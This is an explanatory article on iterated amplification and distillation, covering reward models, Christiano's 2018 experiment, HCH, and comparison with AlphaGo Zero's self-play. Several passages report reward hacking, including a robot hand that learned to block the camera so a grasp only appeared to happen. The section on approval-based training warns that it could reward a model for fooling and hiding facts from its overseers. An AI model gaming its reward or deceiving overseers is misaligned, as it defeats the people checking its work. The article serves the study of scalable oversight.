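# Bootstrapping reward models from weaker models: what iterated amplification and distillation promises about alignment

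## Why train a strong model with a weaker one?

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training artificial intelligence (AI) systems on tasks that no person can perform or judge unaided. Paul Christiano, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and then at OpenAI, developed it in posts and papers between 2016 and 2018. A person and many copies of an existing model form a slower but more capable team. A new model learns to match the team's answers, copies of it replace the old ones, and the cycle repeats. Building the team is called *amplification*, and training one fast model to reproduce a slower system's behaviour, or to score well by its judgement, is called *distillation*. Many writers therefore call the method iterated distillation and amplification (IDA).

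The method belongs to *scalable oversight*, the study of how to supervise AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the difficulty is getting a reliable reward signal when supervision is scarce or the supervisor is less capable than the system.

### Where a training signal comes from

A machine-learning system learns from a training signal, a measure of how well it is doing. The signal may be a set of correct answers to copy, or a reward, which is a number that goes up when the system does well. Machine-learning theory usually starts from a signal that already exists, but OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) pointed out that in practice the signal has to come from somewhere.

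In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by what can provide the training signal. For some tasks, a short program can do it, such as by working out who won a game of Go or checking that a list of numbers is in order. Other tasks need a person. Nobody has a formula for driving well, but people can demonstrate good driving or grade it. Tasks in the third group, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, are beyond both. No one person can do the work or take in enough of it to grade someone else's.

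The paper's main example is the design of a public transit system. Suppose a city has two designs and wants an AI to pick the better one. Developers could train the AI to imitate human planners, but the planners' judgements may be far from the best possible. They could train it on how transit systems turn out in the long run, but each new result would take about ten years to arrive. Or they could train it on a quick measure, such as passenger satisfaction in the first month, but the AI would then learn to pick designs that please passengers in that month, even if they work less well in the long run.

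People can still judge parts of the problem. A planner can look up what comparable lines cost to build, or check which neighbourhoods would lose a service. Christiano and colleagues bet that answers to enough small questions will add up to a sound judgement of the whole design. Combining the answers partly depends on values, such as how much money reliability is worth, and they hoped the model would learn those values along with the facts.

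Human judgement already falls short on things much simpler than transit systems. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which people checked a model's summaries of short texts and missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

### From comparisons to a score

For tasks that people can judge, the usual technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that it could work at scale. Raters watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the clip they preferred, which typically took three to five seconds. They found it much easier to compare two clips consistently than to score each one.

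A *reward model* then learned to predict the raters' choices. It gives every clip a score, r, and the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a person will prefer one clip to the other:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If clip *a* scores 2 and clip *b* scores 1, the gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose *a* 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Elo ratings in chess also use the gap in points between two players to give the odds of a win. Adding ten to every score would not change any prediction, because only the gap matters.

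Training compares these predictions with the raters' choices. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked *a* and 1.31 if the rater picked *b*. The training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty across all comparisons. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater had answered at random, because people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious.

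The scores then train a second model, the *policy*, which acts or answers questions. The reward model scores what the policy does, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This takes little human effort, since raters in the 2017 experiments saw less than 1% of what the policy did. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took under an hour, even though nobody had written a reward function for backflips. By 2023 the technique had become the central method for adapting large language models to what people want.

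### When the score and the goal come apart

A reward model is an estimate from limited data, so some of its scores are wrong. Training a policy is a search for high-scoring behaviour, and it finds both good behaviour and behaviour that the reward model overrates. The harder the search, the more overrated behaviour it finds. Researchers call this *over-optimisation* or *reward hacking*. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

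In Pong, for example, when Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of what makes for good play. The policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots. Collecting new comparisons as the policy changed helped to prevent this.

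Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the pattern more systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one fixed reward model in place of human raters so that they could always measure the "true" score. They then trained policies on other reward models trained to imitate it. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its true score rose at first and then fell.

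More data delays the fall in true score, but with sharply diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the stand-in for people and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its choices. Each small model then picked the best of up to 8,192 candidate answers. As the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the best true score the small models could reach grew roughly in line with √(log M). Taken literally, this means that doubling the gain requires raising M to the fourth power, which from 600 comparisons comes to about 130 billion. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and on that curve squaring M would double the gain.

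In both of these experiments the judge was right by definition, so they tested only how well a reward model could copy it. A human judge can be wrong. Casper and colleagues describe a case in which raters watched flat images of a robot hand and rewarded it for grasping an object. The policy learned to move the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen. More comparisons from the same raters, looking at the same images, would have trained the reward model to copy their mistake more exactly. The remedy is a better judge, and iterated amplification is an attempt to build one.

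### Aligned and capable

Christiano uses *overseer* for the person, model or team whose answers or judgements train another model. The obvious overseer for a task like the transit system would be an AI that understands transit better than any planner, but people would need grounds for trusting its judgements, and they have no tested way of training such a system to be trustworthy. They can instead start with a weaker overseer, either a person, whose aims are the ones that matter, or a model so limited that a person can check its work.

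The argument depends on distinguishing a system's trustworthiness from its *capability*, meaning what it can get done. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, an April 2018 post, Christiano calls an AI *aligned* with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. Suppose an assistant buys apples because it believes its employer likes them, but the employer prefers oranges. The assistant has made a mistake, but it is still aligned. Teaching it more about its employer's tastes would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

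Christiano admits that the definition is extremely imprecise. It is unclear what "trying" means for a neural network, and the question of alignment may be meaningless for a system too simple to recognise the person it works for. Still, if the distinction holds, a model can be both weak and aligned, and people can rely on such a model for limited help.

Existing training methods tend to gain capability at the expense of alignment, or the reverse. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post that summarises Christiano's scheme, ranks them from narrow to broad. In the narrowest methods, a model copies a human expert, or people reward each of its steps for being reasonable. These methods carry less risk, but the model stays close to what people can already do. In the broadest methods, people reward a model for results and let it find its own way to them. It may then discover strategies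 no person would have thought of, including some that exploit whatever the reward leaves out. Iterated amplification uses only narrow methods and aims to gain extra capability by running many fast copies of the model on one problem.

### Bootstrapping

*Bootstrapping* means using each model to help train or judge a more capable successor. In its simplest form, a person trains a weak model and makes sure that it is aligned. Given plenty of time, the person and the model can together judge work that the person could not judge alone. This lets them train a slightly stronger model, which replaces the first as the person's helper. The argument resembles mathematical induction. An aligned person is the base case, and if every step preserves alignment, the last model is as aligned as the first, however capable it is. A fault in any step can carry over into all the later ones.

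In Christiano's scheme, "weaker" describes each copy that helps to train the new model. The new model is stronger than any one copy but no stronger than the whole team, whose answers it learns to match. Later researchers have also trained strong models directly on the labels of a single weak one, which is a different and harder test. Both approaches are attractive for much the same reason. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that if weak oversight can reliably produce a stronger aligned system, developers need not depend on human supervision alone once models surpass people.

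*Scalable AI control* (Christiano, 2017), a set of slides from January of that year, gives an early outline of the scheme. Under the heading "Bootstrapping reward functions for RL" (reinforcement learning), the slides describe an expert training a weak agent, thinking with it for longer to find better decisions, and repeating the process. One slide shows only the first line of a function called "hopefully_aligned_agent", with an ellipsis in place of the remaining code. Another lists unsolved problems, including how to ensure that the expert and agent, given extra time, outperform the agent alone while staying aligned.

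The 2018 paper with Shlegeris and Amodei filled in part of the code and tested the cycle on five small algorithmic puzzles, with a program in place of the human. Late that year, Christiano collected the posts into a series. Its preface, which appears on the LessWrong forum page *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?*, describes the idea as a research program rather than a worked-out solution.

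It has not become standard practice since. As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such oversight protocols in production. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes it as unclear whether iterated amplification and related methods would work on open-ended research tasks, where even experts have trouble recognising a good answer.

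The proposal raises three questions. The first is whether the cycle makes models more capable at all, since a team of weak models might only repeat its members' mistakes. The second is whether it keeps the models aligned, both when aligned copies work as a group and when a new model learns from that group. The third is where the reward comes from. Christiano's 2017 slides were about building a reward function, but the models in the 2018 experiments learned by copying answers and never received a reward.

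## How does iterated amplification work?

The main parts of the 2018 algorithm are an expert, H, who knows how to break a question into smaller ones, and a model, X, which is trained to answer questions directly. H works with several copies of X as a team, which Christiano and colleagues call Amplify^H(X), and they train X to predict the team's answers.

### The expert and the copies

To answer a question, the expert thinks of a subquestion that would help, gives it to a copy of X and reads the reply. The next subquestion may depend on that reply. After a fixed number of subquestions, the expert combines the replies into an answer. Each copy works without access to the other copies' replies.

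OpenAI gives the example of defending a collection of servers and routers. An expert could ask about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. Each question splits further until the pieces are small enough for a person to handle alone, such as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. So the expert must be able to split a task into clear smaller parts and solve the smallest ones.

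*Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) compares these abilities to the two parts of a recursive algorithm, which solves a problem by calling itself on smaller versions of the same problem. The smallest versions are the base case, and splitting the problem is the recursive step. In the paper's multiplication example, a model can add, knows its single-digit products and can multiply by ten. It can then work out 8 × 17 as 8 × 10 plus 8 × 7, and longer products by splitting them several times.

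Some questions come with more material than the expert could read, such as a hundred-page design document. Christiano and colleagues call this material the *context*. X takes in all of it, while H looks only at small pieces. In their experiments, H did this by asking *primitive questions*, which ask for a single fact from the context. H immediately gets the correct answer to these, without going through X. All other answers H receives come from X and may be wrong.

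### A worked example

One of the five test problems is easy to follow by hand. A permutation, σ, is a rule that sends each position in a set to a position of its own, so that no two end up in the same place. Take eight positions and this rule:

1 → 4 → 7 → 2 → 8 → 5 → 3 → 6 → 1

Write σ^k(x) for the position that k moves lead to from position x. The expert can look up any single move, and knows how to split longer journeys:

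σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x))

σ^(2k+1)(x) = σ(σ^k(σ^k(x)))

In words, an even number of moves is two equal halves, and an odd number is two equal halves plus one move. Suppose the question is where 13 moves from position 1 lead. Since 13 = 6 + 6 + 1, the expert takes three steps:

1. Ask X where six moves from position 1 lead. X answers 3.
2. Ask X where six moves from position 3 lead. X answers 8.
3. Look up one move from position 8, which leads to 5.

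The answer is 5, and counting along the rule confirms it. The team can only do this once X can handle six moves. X learned to handle six moves from earlier teams, in which the expert split them into two sets of three. It learned to handle three moves from an expert who looked up three single moves.

The expert needs no help from X when k is 2 or 3, because half of either number, rounded down, is one move. From there, each level can handle roughly twice as many moves as the level below.

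| Number of moves (k) | What the expert asks X |
|---|---|
| 2–3 | Nothing, because lookups are enough |
| 4–7 | Questions with k = 2 or 3 |
| 8–15 | Questions with k = 4 to 7 |
| 16–31 | Questions with k = 8 to 15 |
| 32–63 | Questions with k = 16 to 31 |

Without any training, every question would have to be split into single moves. Answering a question with 63 moves would take 31 copies of the expert and 63 lookups. Once X can answer 31-move questions, one expert can answer the 63-move question with two questions to X and one lookup. In the distillation half of the cycle, X then trains on the results until it can answer 63-move questions in a single step.

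Christiano and colleagues use halving only to produce answers for X to learn from, and X may reach those answers in a completely different way. In the example, eight moves lead back to the start, so 13 moves end in the same place as five. X can learn shortcuts like that even if the expert does not know them.

### How the training runs

The levels in the table suggest training X on one level at a time. In practice, Christiano and colleagues ran four processes in parallel, on questions of all levels:

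1. **Recording the expert.** The system draws a question at random, and H answers it with help from X. The system stores a transcript with each subquestion, each reply and the final answer.
2. **Imitating the expert.** A second model, H′, learns from the transcripts to predict what H will do next, whether that is asking a particular subquestion or giving a final answer.
3. **Producing answers.** The system draws many more questions, and H′ takes the expert's place. This automated team, Amplify^H′(X), answers them.
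4. **Training X.** X learns to predict the automated team's answer from the question alone, without seeing any of the subquestions.

H′ saves the expert's time. It has to learn only how to split questions and combine replies, which takes far fewer examples than learning to solve whole problems. But it has to keep learning, because H's decisions depend on X's replies, which change as X trains. Early on, most of these replies are useless, and H often returns a question mark because they contradict each other or settle nothing. An H′ trained only on those early transcripts would have seen few examples of what H does with good replies.

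At the start, X answers at random, so the team can do only what H can do alone. X learns to copy those simple answers. H can then use them to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those answers as well. Christiano and colleagues describe X as chasing a moving target, since X is part of the team it is trained to match. The team has to stay ahead, or X has nothing more to learn from it. According to *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), an overview that includes comments by Christiano, the cycle makes progress only when the ability *a* that amplification adds is greater than the ability *d* that distillation loses.

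Errors at one level can also cause errors at the next. If X gets 98% of six-move questions right, and its errors are independent, a team that needs two of those answers will get about 96% of 13-move questions right. Christiano and colleagues saw this pattern in the permutation task. The team was slightly less accurate at each level than X was at the level below, and X was always less accurate than the team it was copying. The team quickly became almost perfect at two and three moves, where it did not need X, so the higher levels had a reliable base to build on.

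A model that learns from its own output can also become unstable. To reduce this risk, the researchers built the team from a running average of X's recent versions, over about 1,000 training batches, instead of the latest version. Early trials suggested that this made training steadier without noticeably slowing it down.

In iterated amplification, the only standard for a good answer is the one implicit in how the human, H, splits questions and combines the replies. The game-playing system AlphaGo Zero also learns from a slower version of itself, but it has an external standard, because the rules of Go determine who has won.

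### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested the algorithm on five problems that already had efficient solutions but withheld those solutions from the system. The last column of the table shows how many times the system queried H during training.

| Task | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where do k moves from x lead? | Into two halves, plus one move if k is odd | 7,000 |
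| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined in terms of other variables? | Look up the definition, then ask for the value of each variable in it | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to, over all inputs that match a pattern with blanks? | Fill the first blank with 0 and then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Union find | In a network of separate clusters, what label belongs to the cluster containing x? | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled point, then ask for the label of that point's cluster | 20,000 |
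| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y in a network of one-way links? | Ask for the first stop on the way, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |

The shortest-path task shows that the expert does not always have to ask X a smaller question. To find the first stop on the way from x to y, H asks X that same question and gets a candidate. H gets a second candidate by asking again or looking up a random neighbour of x, then checks whether each is next to x. If only one is, H returns it. If both are, H returns the one that is closer to y by X's distance estimates. At first this does little better than picking a neighbour at random, but each comparison tends to improve the guess, and X learns from the improved guesses.

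The researchers trained a separate copy of X for each task and started with small problems, such as permutations of eight positions. Whenever X could predict at least 85% of the team's answers, the researchers raised the difficulty, up to a size of 64. They excluded question marks from this percentage because X could have scored well by learning to predict that the team would give up.

For comparison, they trained the same kind of model by ordinary supervised learning, giving it questions with the true answers. Iterated amplification reached comparable accuracy on all five tasks and needed at most modestly more training steps. A third of the test questions were of the largest size. OpenAI explained that the aim was to match supervised learning with less information, not to beat it.

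Supervised learning needed tens of millions of true answers, while iterated amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the expert, H. At one minute per call, 24,000 calls would take a person 400 hours. Ten million answers at that rate would take 19 years without a break. X still trained on a very large number of examples, but H′ and the copies of X produced them.

Producing each of those examples required between 3 and 10 calls to both H′ and X. X then trained on each example about ten times before the system discarded it, so producing an example took about as much computation as learning from it. Iterated amplification therefore used about twice as much computation per question as supervised learning. The researchers kept the total training time the same by producing examples on a second machine.

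### What the experiment could not test

Because H was a short program rather than a person, the results provide no evidence about whether people can split real tasks into useful parts, or whether a model like H′ could learn how they do it. OpenAI said using people would have introduced complications, and planned to do it later. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more calls to H, and suggested that imitating a person might require a high-quality language model.

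The experiment also couldn't test alignment, because the expert was a program that halves numbers and had no intentions for X to inherit or lose. It could test only whether the cycle makes a model more capable.

All five tasks had answers that a computer could check, so the experiments were inexpensive to run and the researchers could measure accuracy exactly. If the program had split permutations incorrectly, the error would have shown up as wrong answers. But if a planner splits a transit problem badly, X will learn the resulting judgement, and there may be no score to reveal the mistake.

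The training questions were also convenient to choose. X can help with a subquestion only if it has trained on similar ones, so the training questions have to cover everything H might ask. For permutations, the researchers made the five levels in the table equally common. If they had drawn k evenly from 2 to 63, more than half the questions would have been at the top level and only about 3% at the bottom, where learning has to begin. For a realistic task, somebody would have to work out which subquestions an expert is likely to ask, and how often.

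Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would involve learning a reward function from the team and training X to maximise it, but they did not try this approach.

Evans and colleagues point out that distillation would be limited even with a perfect expert. Fully splitting a question can take a number of calls that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and in general no single call can reproduce the result. For example, a small neural network cannot learn to multiply large numbers in one step, even from correct answers. The five tasks avoided this difficulty because they were easy to learn with supervised learning. When a task is too hard to distil completely, Evans and colleagues suggest using the fast model where it is reliable and the slower team elsewhere.

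In mid-2019, the 2018 paper was the only published implementation of iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). It was still the standard reference in 2025, when *Expert Survey*, a study of research priorities in AI reliability and security, gave it as the example of work on IDA. By then some developers were using the name more loosely. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) announced language models of 3 to 70 billion parameters trained through "Iterated Distillation and Amplification". In the company's version, amplification means using more computation to produce an answer, such as by reasoning step by step, sampling several answers or checking them. The model then trains on the results. Deep Cogito's models outperformed the best open models of the same size on most standard benchmarks. This is evidence that such a cycle can make language models more capable, but the company's description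 doesn't include an expert who splits questions, and Christiano's scheme relies on that expert to set the standard for a good answer.

### A person consulting copies of themselves

Suppose that the expert is a person and that training works perfectly, so that X always gives exactly the answer the team would give. More training would then change nothing:

X = Amplify^H(X)

Mathematicians call this a *fixed point*. Suppose a planner compares two transit designs with help from copies of X. Each copy answers as the planner would if she had X's help. Those imagined planners can also consult copies of X, which answer in the same way, and so on without end. In effect, the planner is at the top of a tree of copies of herself. She gives each copy part of the problem, and each copy can pass on smaller parts. Christiano calls this ideal HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

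The tree for the question about 13 moves has only seven copies of the expert. One handles the whole question, two handle six moves each, and four handle three moves each. A hard question about the world might need far more. If every copy asked ten subquestions and the tree had ten levels below the top, it would contain about 11 billion copies.

Nobody could assemble such a tree, and no real model would match it exactly. Hubinger (2020) notes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that X would reach HCH only with unlimited data, unlimited training time and an infinitely large model. The ideal is still useful because it describes the goal of the training. People don't need to know how a particular neural network works to ask whether a tree of careful planners would give good answers.

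The tree gives a definite answer only if the splitting ends. If the planner always passed her question on unchanged and repeated whatever she heard back, no copy would do any work, and any answer would satisfy the equation. Halving a permutation avoids this because it always ends in lookups. A person would need to follow a similar rule, such as asking only questions that are easier than the one they were given.

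Researchers have also varied how much the copies can tell each other. In the simplest version, each copy answers one question and then disappears. Ought, a research organisation that studied how to split up reasoning, describes a version called strong HCH in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. In strong HCH, each reply comes with a pointer, which works like an address for the copy that gave it. The planner can use the pointer to send that copy a follow-up question, or include it in a message to another copy. She can also go back to the copy as it was before the follow-up and ask something else.

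### Imitation or approval

Hubinger uses the term *imitative amplification* for training X to copy the team's answers, as in the 2018 experiment. In *approval-based amplification*, X proposes an answer and the team judges it. In the transit example, with imitation, the team writes a report comparing the two designs, and X learns to write the same report. With approval, X writes the report, the planner examines and scores it with help from other copies of X, and training makes high-scoring reports more likely.

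The case for approval rests on the common view that it is easier to recognise a good answer than to produce one. If that is true of the planner, X may find arguments that she would never have thought of but can recognise as sound. X gets no credit for them under imitation, because the team would not have written them. Hubinger adds that approval may carry more information than an automatic measure of how closely two answers match, and so make training more efficient, though a powerful language model might also provide a good automatic measure.

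Imitation is also a problem when X can't reproduce the team's answers. If X copies most of a proof but gets one step wrong, its version may match the original almost word for word and still be worthless. A judge could give that proof a low score and reward X for a simpler answer it can get right.

The danger with approval is reward hacking. X might learn to write reports that sound convincing but are wrong. The developers will notice flaws that appear quickly, but if the flaws take years to appear, as they might with a transit system, approval could look like the better method for a long time. Hubinger also warns that this kind of training directly rewards X for fooling the person in the team, and could make X more likely to hide facts from its overseers.

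The two methods also differ in what perfect training would produce. Imitation leads to HCH, a tree made entirely of people, while approval leads to a tree in which people alternate with models, and each model acts to get the approval of the team that judged it. Predicting what the second tree would do requires knowing both how people behave and what each model would do to get a high score. Hubinger thinks it would be quite difficult to guarantee that the result is aligned.

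As a possible compromise, the person could decide on an answer before seeing X's, then score X's answer by how close it comes. Perfect training would then lead to HCH again, but X could no longer earn credit for a better answer than the person's.

In a comment in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, Christiano said he preferred to do distillation by maximising the overseer's approval. He stressed that the overseer would be a team of a person and AI systems, because a person alone "won't be able to understand what the AI is doing at all". His proposal therefore depends on the team judging better than any of its members could, and well enough to notice when the AI being trained gives a bad answer to win approval.

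## How does it differ from self-play in games?

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that had learned Go by playing against itself. It started from random moves and saw no human games. After three days of training it beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0.

A day after AlphaGo Zero's announcement, Christiano published a post comparing it with iterated amplification. Both methods train a fast model to match a slower system built from many calls to that model, but only AlphaGo Zero also learns from who won each game.

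### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the program's single neural network, which takes in a board position and makes two predictions. It gives each possible move a probability, p, and the position a value, v, which predicts the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

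The program does not simply play the most probable move. It first runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which consists of 1,600 short simulations of how play might continue. At each step of a simulation, it picks the move with the highest total of

Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move, P is the network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. Early simulations therefore favor moves with a high P, and later ones concentrate on moves with a high Q. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the averages along the path that led there. If a simulation reaches the end of a game, the search uses the actual result instead of the network's evaluation.

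The search then turns its counts into a new set of probabilities, π. Early in a game, a move that accounts for 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations gets a probability of 75%. These probabilities usually favour much stronger moves than the network's own probabilities do.

The program plays a whole game in this way, and the rules determine the result, z, which is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. The network then trains on positions from many such games to reduce

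(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term grows when the predicted result is far from the real one. The second grows when the network's move probabilities differ from those of the search. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which produces better games to learn from. In the three-day run, the program played 4.9 million games. A new version of the network could generate training games only after winning more than 55% of a 400-game match against the best version so far.

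AlphaGo Zero's network never played as well alone as it did with search. After a longer, 40-day run with a larger network, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, but the network alone was rated 3,055, slightly below DeepMind's 2015 program. Silver and colleagues equate a 200-point lead with a 75% chance of winning. Taken literally, a 2,130-point lead means odds of more than 100,000 to 1 in favor of the version with search.

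### Matching the parts

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano treated tree search as the amplification step. The network without search is the weak model, and training it towards the search result is distillation.

| AlphaGo Zero | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|
| The network suggests a move | X answers a question directly |
| Tree search calls the network many times | A person calls X many times |
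| The network learns to match the search | X learns to match the team |
| The network learns to predict who won | No equivalent |

This pattern is more generally called *expert iteration*, a name from a 2017 paper by Anthony, Tian and Barber. A slow search acts as the expert, a fast network learns to imitate it, and the improved network makes the search stronger. Christiano and colleagues call their own method very similar, but say the key difference is that it has no *external objective*. An external objective is a measure of success that does not depend on any learned judgement, such as the rules that decide who won a game.

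A later LessWrong post objected that Christiano had confused AlphaGo Zero with AlphaGo Fan, the 2015 program. Christiano mistakenly described the amplification step as tree search plus a *rollout*, a fast simulated game played to the end to see who wins. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, list the absence of rollouts among the differences from earlier versions. The post also complained that Christiano seemed to describe a network that finishes training before the search begins, which was true of AlphaGo Fan. That complaint is weaker, because Christiano went on to correctly say that AlphaGo Zero's network is trained to match a search that keeps improving.

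In AlphaGo Fan, every search included simulated games with real results. AlphaGo Zero's search relies mostly on the network's learned evaluations of unfinished positions, much as a team in iterated amplification relies on X, the model being trained. Real results affect AlphaGo Zero mostly after the search, when the network trains on finished games.

### What a finished game adds

Christiano was mainly interested in what AlphaGo Zero converges towards. He describes the program as applying an operation that improves its policy and converging towards a fixed point of that operation, rather than simply maximising a reward function. If researchers could find an operation that improved a policy and kept it aligned, they could run the same algorithm and get a powerful, aligned system. Tree search would not qualify, because searching hard for a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment.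 Christiano thought that letting a policy "think longer" might preserve it.

However, the quality of a fixed point depends on the operation that produces it, and in Go that operation includes finished games. Suppose the network valued every position at 0 and no game or simulation ever reached an end. Q would be 0 for every move, so the search would try moves roughly in proportion to p and return p. Any policy would then be a fixed point, including one that played terribly.

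Charlie Steiner made a similar point in a comment on the post, writing that tree search works as amplification partly because "eventually someone actually wins the game", which keeps the network's predictions tied to reality. Steiner withdrew other parts of the comment after realising that the "tree" in iterated amplification is a tree of questions and subquestions. But Christiano accepted the point about winning, agreeing that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable. He gave this as part of the motivation for running experiments.

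Another commenter asked whether iterated amplification is also grounded, since every chain of subquestions eventually reaches someone who answers without help. The reply was that a game of Go produces a winner even if both players move at random. In amplification, a person at the bottom of the tree can supply a correct fact, but there is no check at the top on whether the levels in between used it properly.

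### Perfect agreement on wrong answers

A small change to the permutation task from the 2018 experiment shows what can go wrong. Suppose the programmer forgets the extra move that an odd number needs after its two equal halves, so that the rule for odd numbers becomes:

σ^(2k+1)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x))

The team now answers a three-move question by making two moves. It answers a six-move question by joining two of those answers, for a total of four moves, and a 13-move question by joining two six-move answers, for a total of eight. In general, it rounds every k down to the nearest power of two.

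| Number of moves in the question (k) | Number of moves the team makes |
|---|---|
| 2–3 | 2 |
| 4–7 | 4 |
| 8–15 | 8 |
| 16–31 | 16 |
| 32–63 | 32 |

In the eight-position example, 13 moves from position 1 should lead to position 5, but the team answers 1 because eight moves lead back to the start.

Training would still converge. The faulty answers follow a simple pattern, so they should be at least as easy for X to learn as the correct ones. Once X has learned them, it agrees with the team on every question, and the equation X = Amplify^H(X) holds exactly. Every fact the expert looks up is correct. X would also move on to larger problems on schedule, because the 85% threshold in the 2018 experiment measured agreement with the team.

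Yet with permutations of 64 positions, and questions drawn as they were in 2018, only about 23% of the answers would be right. In most of those cases k really is a power of two. The rest are right by chance, because moves run in loops and different numbers of moves can end in the same place.

Agreement between the model and the team is therefore evidence only that training has finished, not that either is correct. A Go program with a comparable fault in its search would lose games to programs without the fault, so even someone who knew nothing about how the search worked could see the problem in its rating.

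### Repairing mistakes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of Christiano's scheme, offered a counterexample that does not depend on a faulty rule. In it, a network plays Go and chooses a slightly better move if it runs for longer, with its output fed back in as input. A second network learns to jump straight to the state that the first would reach after 100 passes. The first network then runs for 200 more passes from that state, and the cycle repeats. Even if the original network played to win, the final one may not, and it may not be much better at Go. Extra passes may stop improving its moves, so that it settles on whatever evaluation it has reached, and the scheme allows no outside loss function to show whether its play is getting better or worse.

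In reply, Christiano agreed that amplification works no better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time. He did not think this was a strong objection, because he expects people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each of them has only a short time. Yudkowsky accepted that a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano would be less of a problem, but in the version he had heard, each copy worked for only a day. The central question is whether human reasoning keeps improving as more of it is added in short pieces. AlphaGo Zero's success is weak evidence on this, because the result of a game could always correct its search.

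*A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* (Alex Mennen, 2018) uses Go to distinguish two kinds of error. A Go program can be aligned but weak, trying to win but usually failing. It can also be capable but misaligned. If its network gave high values to arbitrary positions, tree search would become very good at reaching those positions, whether or not they led to a win.

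AlphaGo Zero can make mistakes of the second kind, but its search tends to correct them. Suppose the network gives a losing position a value of 0.8. If the search then visits 99 later positions and the network values those at −0.5 on average, the average for the whole line of play falls to about −0.49. Search therefore improves both capability and alignment. Retraining makes both slightly worse because the network only approximates the search result, but this loss is smaller than the gain from search, so AlphaGo Zero improves overall.

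Mennen concluded that iterated amplification does not need perfect distillation either. Distillation can do some damage to alignment, as long as the next amplification step repairs it. In Go, that repair depends on later positions being easier to judge than earlier ones, and on finished games needing no judgement. If the network overrated every position along a line of play, the search would not reveal the error until a game ended.

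Mennen relied on the human overseer to correct errors about human values. How well this would work depends on the error. If X slightly underestimates the cost of building new train lines after distillation, a planner can catch the error by looking up what similar lines cost. If X instead gives slightly too little weight to reliability, there is no fact to look up, and more copies of X would not help because they all share the bias. The planner has to notice from their reports that the conclusion is not what she would want. In the 2018 design, she would also have to notice this often enough for H′, the model that imitates her, to learn to do the same. The closest equivalent to the result of a finished game is how the transit system turns out, which takes about ten years to see.

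### Language models checked by a program

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models with a form of self-play in which a model writes problems and learns by solving them. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) distinguishes *grounded* systems, which check answers against something outside the model, from *ungrounded* ones, which do not.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a Python interpreter as the outside check. Each problem leaves out a program, its input or its output, so the model has to write the program, find an input that would produce the output, or predict the output. The interpreter runs the code, so the right answer never depends on the model's judgment. When the model writes problems, its reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always or never succeeds.

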